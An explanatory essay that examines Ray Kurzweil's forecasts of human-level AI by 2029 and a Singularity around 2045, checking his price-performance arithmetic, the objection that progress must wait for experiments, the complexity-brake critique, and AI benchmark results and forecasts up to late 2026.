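# Ray Kurzweil's singularity timeline and the objection that progress must wait for experiments

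## What Kurzweil predicts and what "singularity" means

Ray Kurzweil is an American inventor and writer who began working on artificial intelligence in the 1960s and is now a Principal Researcher and "AI Visionary" at Google. By 1976 he had built a machine that read printed pages aloud for blind people, according to a profile in the NZ Herald. He is best known today for predicting that AI will reach human level by 2029 and that a transformation he calls the Singularity will follow around 2045.

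Kurzweil set the later date in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and kept it in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024). In the 2024 book, he traces the 2029 date to *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), which appeared when many observers thought no machine would ever reach the level he predicted. He bases both dates on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the claim that information technologies improve exponentially because each generation helps to design the next.

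| Forecast | Date | When Kurzweil made it |
|---|---|---|
| AI passes a demanding Turing test, his sign of human-level AI | by 2029 | 1999, by his own account; repeated in 2005 and 2024 |
| Human brains connect directly to computers in the cloud | 2030s | 2024; the 2005 book has microscopic robots in the brain extending human intelligence |
| The Singularity | around 2045 | 2005; repeated in 2024 |

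In a Turing test, judges exchange text messages with a machine and with people, and the machine passes if the judges cannot tell which is which. Kurzweil thinks a machine that passes under strict rules has mastered language and common sense. In conversation he sometimes makes a stronger prediction for 2029. In Science Friday's *'The Singularity Is Nearer,' Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), a radio interview, he said that his 1999 forecast also covered AGI (artificial general intelligence), meaning that "a computer can do anything a human can do". He added that AGI would probably come before 2029, but he did not change his 2045 date for the singularity.

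Kurzweil's forecast for the 2030s connects the other two. He expects a link between the cloud and the upper layers of the neocortex, the outer part of the brain that handles abstract thought. He writes that by the time this link exists, the nonbiological part of a person's mind will have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part, and that by 2045 the mind will have expanded many millionfold.

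### Three ideas under one word

The mathematician John von Neumann seems to have been the first to speak of a singularity in human history. In the 1950s he remarked that ever-faster technical progress appeared to be heading for a point beyond which human affairs, as people knew them, could not continue. The word has since taken on three separate meanings, which differ in what has to happen for the singularity to have arrived.

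In 1965, the British statistician I. J. Good described what he called an "intelligence explosion". If a machine far surpassed every human at every intellectual activity, it could also design better machines than people can, since designing machines is an intellectual activity. Those machines could design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. People would have no part in the process after the first such machine, which Good called the last invention they need ever make. In the passage that Kurzweil reprints, Good discusses designing machines but does not mention building or testing them.

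Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, was more concerned with what people can foresee. In a 1993 paper for a symposium that NASA organised, he compared human thought with evolution. Animals adapt only as fast as natural selection works, because each variation has to live or die in the world. Humans can run "what if" trials in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that machines that ran such trials faster still would open a gap as wide as the one between people and animals, and that the old rules would then no longer hold. People today could no more foresee what would follow than an animal could foresee human history. He wrote that he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030.

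Vinge's comparison with animals implies an answer to the objection that progress must wait for experiments. If mental simulation can replace a real trial, faster thinking means faster progress. The strength of this answer depends on how accurately the simulation matches the world, which the comparison does not establish.

Kurzweil expects people to merge with machines in the Singularity, taking machine intelligence into their own minds and advancing with it. In Good's account, machines leave people behind. Kurzweil also thinks he can predict some of what lies beyond Vinge's horizon. In 2005 he called this difficult but not impossible, and wrote at length about what he expected.

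Kurzweil also insists that the word "singularity" is a metaphor. In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function has no defined value. The usual example is 1/*x*, which grows past every limit as *x* shrinks towards zero. Exponential growth, by contrast, is finite at every date. A quantity that starts at *N* and doubles every *T* years reaches *N* × 2^(*t*/*T*) after *t* years. To reach infinity on a particular day, the doublings would have to speed up without limit, the first taking a year, the next six months, the next three, so that infinitely many fitted into two years. Kurzweil doesn't forecast this. His 2005 book describes growth rates that will look nearly vertical to people without enhancement but remain finite, and in 2024 he repeats that exponential growth "does not imply infinity". He uses the metaphor to evoke a black hole's horizon, as an image of a change too large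 for present minds to grasp. He expects even that limit to be temporary, since people will improve their own minds quickly enough to keep up.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the dangers of AI, argued in 2007 that these ideas conflict, because Kurzweil extends existing trend lines through the arrival of self-improving AI, whereas Good expects a sudden upswing at that point and Vinge expects prediction to fail. In popular use, people often mix them. A 2026 newsletter, Metatrends' *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future (with 86% Accuracy)*, describes Kurzweil's 2045 as the point where AI surpasses all human intelligence combined and starts to improve itself, which is much closer to Good's idea. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that "we are now in the singularity", and in October Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund that it had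 begun that year. Neither statement can refer to Kurzweil's merger, because the millionfold growth of human minds that he predicts has not happened.

### How Kurzweil's own definition moved

Kurzweil has kept the year 2045 but changed what he measures by it. In 2005 he measured the output of machine intelligence. In *A singularity q + a*, published alongside the book, Kurzweil (2005) describes people merging with their technology, with tiny robots working in their bodies and brains, but calls this "just the precursor" to the Singularity. In his account, the Singularity comes when machines redesign themselves so quickly that people without enhancement can no longer follow. He dates it to 2045 because he expects the nonbiological intelligence created in that one year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005.

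It is hard to say why Kurzweil sets the mark at a billion. AI Impacts, in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, an analysis of the book's argument, notes that on his own figures the computing power built each year would already match the capacity of all living human brains in the early 2030s. Kurzweil does not call that a singularity because, he argues, it does not yet expand human intelligence profoundly enough. AI Impacts finds it unclear why the events of the mid-2040s would disrupt society profoundly when those of the early 2030s would not. It suggests that the billion might serve as an upper bound, a level by which something disruptive should have happened.

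Kurzweil's later descriptions of the Singularity gradually shift the focus from machines to people. *Ray Kurzweil on the Coming Singularity*, a 2011 notice on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, reported him as saying that by 2045 the intelligence of "our human machine civilization" would have expanded a billionfold. In an undated statement quoted in Futurism's *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045*, he says that humans will multiply their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with what they have made. In his 2024 book, the Singularity is the event in which people merge with AI and give themselves millions of times the computing power that biology gave them.

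The 2005 book already predicted the merger, with billions of microscopic robots in the capillaries of the brain. It treated the merger as a step towards the Singularity, whereas the 2024 definition treats it as the Singularity itself. The two definitions also require very different amounts of intelligence. If every living person had a mind enlarged five million times, the total would be five million times present human intelligence, which is one two-hundredth of the billionfold increase in the 2005 definition. The more important difference is where the added intelligence has to be. Enough chips in enough buildings would satisfy the 2005 definition without changing any human body, while the 2024 definition requires hardware in contact with living brains.

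That makes the later Singularity a medical technology. Kurzweil still expects the hardware to be very small. *„Profetul” singularității*, from the Romanian news agency Mediafax, cites an interview with *The Guardian* in which he said that the robots would enter the brain through its capillaries. Somebody has to show that such devices do not harm healthy people, who have no illness to set against the risk. Observing ten years of safety takes ten years, and if the first useful link arrived in 2035, the middle of the decade that Kurzweil names, that would be all the time left before 2045. The objection that biology is slow concerned what would come of the Singularity under the 2005 definition, but under the 2024 definition it concerns whether the Singularity can arrive on time.

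### The objection, and the two claims inside it

In a thought experiment in his 2005 book, Kurzweil imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than scientists today and thinking a thousand times faster. One calendar year would be like a millennium for them. If both factors rose to a million, he writes, an hour would yield a century of progress. A million hours is about 114 years, so he is counting a century of thinking as a century of progress. Critics argue that new technology also requires experiments, which take as long as the physical processes involved. A human cell in a dish needs roughly a day to divide, so it would not divide once in Kurzweil's hour. A trial that follows patients for five years takes five years no matter who designs it, and factories still have to be built. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, coined the name "thinkism" for the belief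 that intelligence alone can solve such problems.

Two different claims hide in this objection, and a person can accept either without the other.

- **Claim (a):** experiments slow the growth of intelligence itself.
- **Claim (b):** experiments slow what intelligence can deliver.

Claim (a) concerns the loop that Good described. AI research also requires experiments and manufactured chips. Suppose that each generation of AI designed its successor in half the time its predecessor took. With nothing else to wait for, there would be no limit to the number of generations within a fixed period, as with the doublings that take a year, six months and three months. But if every generation also needed a month of unavoidable testing, generations would arrive at a steady rate of at most twelve a year. Twelve large steps a year might still transform the world, so even if claim (a) is true, the growth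 of AI need not be slow in any ordinary sense.

Claim (b) would matter even if claim (a) were false. Machines might far surpass human thought by the mid-2030s and still have to wait to learn whether a drug they had designed was safe. Claim (b) applies directly to Kurzweil's medical forecasts. He told Science Friday that scientific progress now gives people back about four months of life expectancy for each year they live, and that at some point between 2029 and 2035 it will give back the full year. That forecast depends on treatments reaching patients, so it could fail however intelligent AI became.

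Good's intelligence explosion and Kurzweil's 2005 yardstick are vulnerable mainly to claim (a), because both concern the amount of machine intelligence in existence. The merger in Kurzweil's 2024 definition is vulnerable to both claims, because it requires very capable AI that can then deliver a device that works safely inside people.

The strength of either claim depends on two quantities that are easy to confuse, serial time and experimental throughput. Serial time is the calendar time that one experiment needs and that running more experiments in parallel does not shorten. A cheesemaker who wants to know how a recipe tastes after two years of ageing has to wait two years, however many wheels are in the cellar. Experimental throughput is the number of experiments that can finish per unit of time. A baker who bakes each loaf for an hour can try eight recipes in an eight-hour day with one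 oven, or eighty with ten ovens.

More money and equipment can often increase throughput. With them, a cheesemaker can try a hundred recipes at once and learn far more from each tasting. But if each batch depends on what the cheesemaker learned from the last one, only five rounds fit into ten years, however large the cellar. A cleverer cheesemaker can choose recipes well enough to need only two rounds, but the cheese in each round still takes just as long to ripen.

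## The calculation behind the year 2045

Kurzweil reached the year 2045 by extending a trend in the price of computing. He tracks price-performance, the number of computations per second that one inflation-adjusted dollar buys, and uses it to estimate how much computing power the world will produce in a given year. He calculated that by the mid-2040s, one year's production would be a billion times his estimate of the capacity of all human brains. The date depends mainly on how quickly price-performance doubles, and Kurzweil's own later figures show it doubling too slowly to support that date.

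### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil attributes the trend to two feedback loops, which he described in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). Each generation of a technology helps people design the next, and a technology that becomes more cost-effective attracts more money, which speeds up its development. The first loop alone would produce exponential growth with a fixed doubling time. Kurzweil expects the extra money to shorten the doubling time.

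His essay turns this into a small mathematical model. Let *V* be the computing power that a fixed sum buys and *W* the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, so *V* = *c*₁*W*, and that knowledge grows in proportion to the computing power available, so d*W*/d*t* = *c*₂*V*. Together these give d*W*/d*t* = *c*₁*c*₂*W*, which is ordinary exponential growth. He then adds *N*, the amount that people spend on computing, which also grows exponentially. Knowledge now grows as d*W*/d*t* = *c*₂*NV*, and the doubling time gets shorter as *N* rises. The result is a "double exponential", in which the exponent itself grows exponentially. (The simplified formula that Kurzweil prints has an exponent that grows only with the square of time, but his equations do lead to a double exponential.)

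In this model, producing knowledge requires only computation. It has no term for the time needed to build a chip factory or test a new chip. The model therefore rests on the assumption that critics dispute when they say progress must wait for experiments.

As evidence for the law, Kurzweil plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. By his account, speed per $1,000 doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by 2001. The machines used five successive technologies: electromechanical calculators like those in the 1890 US census, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, covers only integrated circuits.

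Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, growing slowly, then quickly, then levelling off. He argues that overall growth continues because a new technology takes over as the old one flattens. Kurzweil (2020), in *celebrating*, a collection of essays for the fifteenth anniversary of *The Singularity Is Near*, gives vacuum tubes as an example. In the 1950s engineers kept shrinking them until the tubes could no longer maintain the vacuum, and by about 1960 transistors already had a strong market in portable radios.

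Kurzweil also estimated the growth of technical progress as a whole. In 2001, he wrote that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of that time, because the rate doubles every decade. His total is about right if each decade is counted at the rate reached by its end. The first decade then brings 20 years of progress, the second 40 and the tenth 10,240, and all ten add up to 20,460. If the rate doubled smoothly over each decade, the total would be about 14,800. Either total is hard to test, because Kurzweil doesn't define a unit for measuring a "year of progress". The 2045 calculation uses only computing per dollar, which is much easier to measure.

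### The derivation, line by line

AI Impacts reconstructed the argument from the 2005 book. With the multiplication written out, it runs as follows.

1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 buys about 10¹⁷ computations per second.
2. By 2030 the world spends $10¹², a trillion dollars, on computing each year, up from somewhat more than $10¹¹ in 2005. A trillion dollars is 10⁹ lots of $1,000, so a year's production comes to 10⁹ × 10¹⁷ = 10²⁶ computations per second.
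3. All living human brains together also perform about 10²⁶ computations per second. In the early 2030s, therefore, the world adds the equivalent of the whole human race's brainpower every year.
4. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 buys 10²⁶ computations per second. The same trillion dollars a year then buys 10³⁵, which is a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

The figure for human brains is also an estimate. In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second for one brain and 2 × 10²⁶ for ten billion people. He acknowledged that other estimates differ widely but argued that even large errors would move his dates by relatively few years. That is true only while computing improves very quickly. A thousandfold error amounts to roughly ten doublings, which take about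 five years at six months each but thirteen years at sixteen months each.

### Thirty doublings in fourteen years

Between the early 2030s and the mid-2040s, the computing that $1,000 buys has to grow from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶, a billionfold increase, or about 30 doublings. If this growth runs from 2031 to 2045, price-performance must double every five to six months. Even if it runs from 2030 to 2047, each doubling must take less than seven months.

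Kurzweil's later figures show a much slower trend. In his 2024 book, he writes that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing as it did in 2005. That is about 13.5 doublings in 18 years, or one every 16 months, the same rate he gives elsewhere in the book. He also reports a 2.8-billionfold gain between 1969 and 2016, or one doubling every 18 months. At 16 months per doubling, a billionfold gain starting in 2031 would take 40 years and be complete around 2071.

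His answer in 2001 was that the doubling time itself would keep shrinking. The essay includes a formula that he fitted to the twentieth-century machines:

computations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

On this curve, price-performance doubles every 14 or 15 months in 2000, every 10 months in 2031 and every 8 months in 2045. Even these rates are too slow for the last step of the derivation, which needs a billionfold gain between 2031 and 2045. The curve gives a gain of about 370,000 times over that period. It reaches 10¹⁷ around 2026 and 10²⁶ around 2049, so the billionfold gain takes 23 years. The 2005 derivation starts about five years later and finishes about four years earlier.

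The derivation can also be read more favourably. AI Impacts gives a range of 10²⁶ to 10²⁹ for yearly production in the early 2030s. With spending at a trillion dollars, $1,000 would have to buy 10²⁰ computations per second to reach the upper figure. Only a millionfold gain would then remain, and at the growth rates of the 2001 formula it would be complete in about 2046. Kurzweil's date is therefore consistent with his model if computing starts at the top of the range and then improves at an accelerating rate. But a single year's production in the early 2030s would then already have a thousand times the capacity of all human brains, and the comparison in the third line of the derivation would no longer hold.

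The growth rate has not accelerated as Kurzweil's 2001 formula predicted. Between 2005 and 2023, the formula implies a gain of about 220,000 times, roughly twenty times the 11,200 he reports. At the actual pace, it would take nearly six more years to make up the difference. In 2001, he stressed that his data curved upwards on a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth makes a straight line. In the 2024 book, he describes the trend from 1939 to 2023 as roughly a straight line on such a scale, yet concludes that "we have kept on schedule for the Singularity".

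In between, he made a forecast that is hard to reconcile with the derivation. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he said that computing per dollar had improved a billionfold since he was a student at MIT and would do so again in the next 25 years. He had entered MIT in 1965, so the first billionfold gain took about 44 years. The forecast implied a doubling every ten months, which was much faster than before but still far slower than a doubling every five or six months.

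Recent measurements of AI chips show slower progress than Kurzweil's 16-month doubling time. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, found that performance per dollar grew by about 49 per cent a year after inflation from early 2023 to the end of 2025, doubling every 1.7 years. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Epoch AI's average is weighted by spending, which favours Nvidia's more expensive hardware, whereas Kurzweil plots the best price-performance available. Three years is also a short period. Still, these data show no sign of the doubling time shrinking towards six months.

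The table shows when $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ computations per second at each of these rates, counting from 2031.

| Growth rate | Starting from 10¹⁷ | Starting from 10²⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 formula (10 months per doubling in 2031, then shortening) | 2053 | 2046 |
| 2009 forecast (10 months) | 2056 | 2048 |
| 2024 book (16 months) | 2071 | 2058 |
| AI chips, 2023–2025 (1.7 years) | 2082 | 2065 |

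Computing production can reach the threshold through higher spending as well as better performance per dollar. Kurzweil held yearly spending at a trillion dollars. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter doubles every nine months, much faster than performance per dollar, because spending is also rising. If all computing grew at that pace from 10²⁶ in 2031, yearly production would reach 10³⁵ in about 2053. But yearly spending would have to rise more than a hundred-thousandfold, to roughly a thousand times today's world economy. Larger budgets can bring the date forward by a few years, but most of the billionfold increase would have to come from better performance per dollar.

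Better software could also get more out of each computation. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), which charts Epoch AI's data on graphics chips, notes that software and algorithms often bring large speed-ups that hardware figures don't include. It is therefore reasonable to expect AI to improve faster than its chips, but this doesn't fix the 2005 calculation, which counts raw computations per second.

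Kurzweil's newer definition of the Singularity fits the measured trend better. Capacity would be a thousand times the brain's own when the link to the cloud first exists, and growing from there to a million times takes ten doublings, or about 13 years at 16 months each. If the link existed by 2032, the hardware could be cheap enough by 2045. The forecast then depends mainly on whether the link is built by 2032, and the price of computing is weak evidence for that.

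### What the billion measures

Kurzweil's choice of a billion as the threshold, which AI Impacts questioned, matters more when growth is slow. At one doubling every 16 months, a threshold of a million times human capacity would be reached 13 years before one of a billion times. Without a reason to prefer one threshold, the calculation gives a range of dates several decades wide, and 2045 is one of them.

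AI Impacts also objects that Kurzweil wants to compare human thought with all the machine thought going on at a given time, but calculates only the computing power manufactured in one year. This leaves out computers built in earlier years that would still be running. AI Impacts expects the difference to be small if hardware lasts only a few years, and a rough calculation supports this. If machines stay in use for four years and production doubles every 16 months, the total in use is about 1.7 times current yearly production. That is less than one doubling, so correcting the error would move the date by about a year.

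A more serious gap is that the calculation does not show what machines could do with their computing power. Kurzweil gives machines an advantage over brains because they are more accurate and can always run at full capacity. AI Impacts replies that some advantages do not make a machine better overall. Kurzweil calls hardware "necessary but not sufficient" and expects the software to come from studying the brain. In the 2005 book, he argued that the resolution of brain scanners and the size of brain databases were doubling about every year, and that working models of the brain followed soon after the data. AI Impacts notes that he never converted this progress into a date, so the argument does not establish that the software would be ready when the hardware was.

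### Curves that level off

Even a doubling every 16 months cannot continue forever. Theodore Modis, a physicist who works on forecasting, has argued that Kurzweil mistakes the early part of an S-curve for an exponential. The standard S-curve is the logistic function, *x* = *M*/(1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *t*₀))), where *M* is the ceiling, *k* the early growth rate and *t*₀ the moment when growth reaches half the ceiling. Far below the ceiling, it is almost identical to an exponential. When the exponential is at 1 per cent of the ceiling, the logistic is only about 1 per cent lower, a gap too small to notice in data on computer prices. Yet the exponential would reach the ceiling in fewer than seven more doublings. A long record of exponential growth is therefore weak evidence of how much growth remains.

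The historian Michael Bess, in *Appendix L*, makes a similar objection with the example of a nuclear chain reaction, in which the number of splitting atoms keeps doubling until the reaction uses up its fuel or blows it apart. He also tries to show that Kurzweil's forecast is absurd. He starts from Kurzweil's claim that the technological achievements of the twentieth century would take only 20 years at the rate of progress in 2000. He then has the next century's worth of progress take 14 years and the one after that 7, halving the time at each step. By the fifteenth step, it takes about eight hours.

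This second argument misrepresents the forecast, so the chain reaction is the better objection. If the rate of progress doubles every ten years, successive blocks of 20 years' progress at the initial rate take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. The blocks keep getting shorter, but not by half each time, and the fifteenth still takes about 11 months. Kurzweil also expects the doubling time to shrink, which would shorten the blocks further, but his model never produces the endless halving that Bess describes.

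Kurzweil answers that new technologies will keep replacing old ones, as has already happened at least four times in computing. In 2001, he predicted that Moore's law would end by 2019 and that three-dimensional circuits would replace flat chips. He also argued that computing would not approach the physical limits of matter and energy in this century. Computing per dollar has kept improving since then, which partly supports him. But four transitions are a small sample, and they don't guarantee that the next technology will improve as quickly as the last. Even if Modis is wrong about a plateau before 2045, a steady trend would still miss Kurzweil's date by decades.

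### The complexity brake

In October 2011, Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves criticized the software side of the forecast in *MIT Technology Review*. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015) summarizes their argument that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that there are three ways to get the software: understand the brain scientifically, copy a brain in detail, or build something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought all three were unlikely to succeed by 2045.

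Allen and Greaves's main reason was what they called the complexity brake. Each advance in understanding the brain reveals another, more complicated level. In a passage reprinted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they wrote that researchers who look more closely keep finding more variation among neurons, so the brain's structure is "getting harder" to understand. If so, existing knowledge does not speed up the growth of new knowledge as Kurzweil's equations require. Scanning the brain does not avoid the problem, because a map of its connections is of little use unless researchers know how the parts behave. Allen and Greaves expected the same brake to slow AI research, and added that science advances irregularly, through discoveries that nobody can schedule.

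AI Impacts concluded that Allen and Greaves's article offered too little evidence to show whether 2045 was out of reach. The article described progress as slow and the remaining distance as long, but measured neither. Kurzweil's claim about software had the same weakness. His doubling rates described scanners and databases, and doubling a scanner's resolution does not necessarily double what scientists understand.

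A week later, Kurzweil (2011) complained in *Kurzweil responds* that Allen appeared not to have read the 2005 book, since he cited only the 2001 essay. In the anniversary essays, Kurzweil answers the problem of complexity by pointing to the size of the human genome, which he puts at about 800 million bytes. Much of it is repetition, including one sequence that occurs 300,000 times, and he estimates that it would compress to 23 million bytes, a fraction of the size of Microsoft Word. He says that a finished brain is about a million times more complicated than the genome, but that the extra complexity comes from partly random wiring and from learning, so engineers would need to reproduce only the compact starting design and let it organise itself.

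The size of a design is a poor guide to how hard it is to discover or understand. The rules of chess fit on a page, and people have studied the game for centuries without exhausting it. The genome also does not build a brain by itself, since it needs living cells to carry out its instructions. But the genome argument is useful in suggesting that, if most of a mind's complexity comes from learning, a fairly simple learning procedure and a lot of experience might produce something that nobody could have designed by hand.

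Language models arrived in much that way. Engineers gave artificial neural networks huge quantities of text and adjusted the strengths of their connections until the networks predicted it well. They had no scientific theory of the brain and no detailed copy of one. Allen and Greaves had considered three routes, and the one that succeeded was building from scratch, where they had also expected the brake to apply. Lincoln Cannon had replied to them in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (2011) that engineers could model systems they did not understand. He was right, though he expected scanning to make it possible.

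Kurzweil's record on this point is mixed. In the 2001 essay, he called reverse engineering the brain the "most compelling scenario" for obtaining the software, but language models were not developed that way. He also described a second possibility, in which engineers would train large neural networks to understand language and then have them read all of the world's literature. He expected computers to be able to read on their own by the 2010s.

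The history of neural networks also partly supports Kurzweil's view of the role of hardware. In the 2024 book, he recalls visiting Frank Rosenblatt, a pioneer of the field, at Cornell in 1964. Rosenblatt's network had a single layer of artificial neurons and failed to recognise letters when their size or font changed. Rosenblatt thought more layers would solve the problem, but he died in 1971 before he could test the idea. Networks with many layers remained impractical until the mid-2010s, when computing and training examples became cheap enough. Allen and Greaves attributed the obstacle to a lack of understanding, but it was partly a lack of computing power. The networks also needed better algorithms and far more data than earlier researchers had.

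The complexity brake did not prevent capable AI, as Allen and Greaves had argued it would. It may be a stronger objection to the Singularity as Kurzweil now defines it. A device that extends the neocortex has to exchange signals with living neurons in a form the brain can use, so the brain's complexity matters again. Perhaps a neural network could learn to translate between the device and the brain without anyone understanding the neural code, as language models learned grammar without a theory of grammar. But it would have to train on recordings from inside human brains, and collecting those depends on surgery and volunteers as well as on cheaper chips.

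## The 2029 forecast and Kurzweil's record

Kurzweil's earlier date, 2029, comes from the falling price of computing, as 2045 does, but it does not depend on a device in anyone's brain. He told Science Friday that he had put human ability at about a trillion calculations per second and worked out when computers would reach it. He probably meant a trillion per dollar, since his latest data point is 135 billion per dollar. That figure is less than three doublings short of a trillion and, at one doubling every 16 months, would reach it around 2027. This calculation covers only the hardware. Whether the software will be ready by 2029 depends on what AI systems can do and on what counts as human level.

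### What would count as success

In 2002, Kurzweil bet Mitchell Kapor, founder of the software company Lotus, that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. They put up $20,000, which will go with interest to a charity of the winner's choice.

Under the rules in *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), three judges exchange text messages with one computer and three people. Each judge spends two hours with each candidate, so one trial takes 24 hours of interviews. The candidates may lie about their lives. To pass, the computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human. The judges also rank the candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two of the three people.

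The ranking makes the test hard even for a perfect imitator. If the judges could not tell the candidates apart, ranked them at random and called the lowest-ranked one the machine, the computer would pass a single trial about 56 per cent of the time. A session has at least three trials, but the rules do not specify how to combine them, so a committee with one member from each side and one neutral member would have to decide. The perfect imitator would pass 92 per cent of three-trial sessions if one success were enough, but only 18 per cent if it had to succeed in all three.

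In *Why I Think I Will Win*, Kapor (2002) stressed that a computer would have to communicate by text at least as well as a person. It would not have to do anything else, so slow experiments could delay this milestone only by slowing AI research itself.

Kurzweil has not claimed that his forecast came true early. In 2014, the organisers of a contest announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that Kurzweil posted a transcript to show how the chatbot fell short, and that he expected a long period of dubious claims.

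Kurzweil has since also used a broader standard. In an interview about his 2024 book, quoted in PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll 'expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045'*, he defined human-level intelligence as the ability of the most skilled people in a given domain. He expected AI to reach it "in most respects" by 2029, but thought the best people might stay ahead for a few more years at things like writing Oscar-winning screenplays or producing new philosophical insights.

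Kurzweil kept the 2029 date when he appeared on the *Moonshots* podcast in January 2026. According to TeamDay's summary, *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction*, his definition of AGI now requires expertise across thousands of fields. He thought people would not be convinced of AGI in 2026, might be in 2027 or 2028, and would all accept it by 2029. He also said the next ten years would bring his "definition of singularity", with everyone at least a thousand times more intelligent. That is hard to reconcile with the millionfold increase in intelligence he expects by 2045.

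A machine could meet the broader standard and still fail the test in the bet, because a machine with expert knowledge of thousands of fields would have to hide most of it to pass as an ordinary person. General acceptance is a third standard, and it depends on what people are willing to call AGI as well as on what the machine can do.

### AI in late 2026

AI has improved very quickly on tests with clear answers. METR, which evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on a range of tasks and estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave estimates of one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about five hours and twenty minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, though a correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to a fifth. By May, METR's estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was 16 hours or more.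 METR warned that its tasks cannot measure reliably beyond 16 hours, so it can no longer tell whether the best models can handle two days of work or two weeks.

Scores on other tests have also come close to the maximum. ARC-AGI-3 consists of interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, reported a best score of 0.5 per cent when the test was released in March 2026. In September, the foundation's report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave Astra's score as 62.7 per cent on the standard set-up and 99.9 per cent with OpenAI's features for managing the model's context. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems maintained by Epoch AI, the best score rose from about 5 per cent in July 2025 to 97.6 per cent in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).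 Epoch AI corrected the problems in between, so the two scores are not strictly comparable.

These results have not settled whether any system is AGI. OpenAI says that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3", but the ARC Prize Foundation does not claim that Astra is AGI, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputes that it is. The scores are strong evidence of expert ability in mathematics and software, where graders can check an answer quickly. They are weaker evidence of expertise across thousands of fields, because in many of them nobody can tell how good a decision was until months or years later.

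### What other forecasters expect

Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus favour Kurzweil in the bet. In Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), the combined forecast of 524 people stood at 85 per cent in September 2025. On a related question, the site's median forecast for when an AI would pass a long Turing test with informed and adversarial judges was April 2029. Forecasters were far less confident about a practical task, giving a 12 per cent chance that before 2030 an AI told to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website would do so within a few months.

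Forecasts for AGI are much further apart, partly because they predict different things. Lee (2026) compares three of them in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Can anyone score the AGI 2027 forecast?"). The investor Nathan Benaich predicts "AGI 2027" in his *State of AI Report 2026* without defining it. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts an "automated coder" that could replace the people who write an AI company's code. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts about AI that outperforms the top tenth of professionals at 90 per cent of non-physical work, for at most five times the cost of a person.

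| Forecaster | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Nathan Benaich | AGI, undefined | 2027 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | AI replaces an AI company's coders | 2028 |
| Metaculus | AI passes a long, adversarial Turing test | April 2029 (median) |
| Kurzweil | AI has expertise across thousands of fields | by 2029 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI outperforms top professionals at most non-physical work | 2050 (median) |

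The institute explained in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) that the median of 2050 is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the panel gave an 80 per cent chance. It has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

None of these definitions clearly requires AI to do physical work, and the institute's excludes it, so the 23 years between the first and last dates cannot reflect a disagreement about robots. The panel's demand for breadth and low cost explains some of the gap, and different views about how quickly AI research can proceed may explain some of it too.

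### How Kurzweil graded himself

Admirers often cite Kurzweil's record in support of the 2029 date. Metatrends, the newsletter of his business partner Peter Diamandis, puts his accuracy at 86 per cent. The figure comes from Kurzweil's own review, *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), which covers 147 predictions for 2009 that he had made in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He marked 115 as correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong. The first two groups make up the 86 per cent.

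Kurzweil called predictions "essentially correct" if he thought they would come true within a year or two. He reasoned that he had made them for whole decades, while his critics had expected him to be wrong by decades or centuries. He applied the same reasoning to his bet with Kapor. In a film he made, a computer fails the test in 2029 and passes in 2033. Kurzweil wrote that Kapor would win the money, but that his own vision of the future would still be essentially correct. That is reasonable if the question is whether machines will ever pass, but it excuses missing the date, which is what made the forecast unusual.

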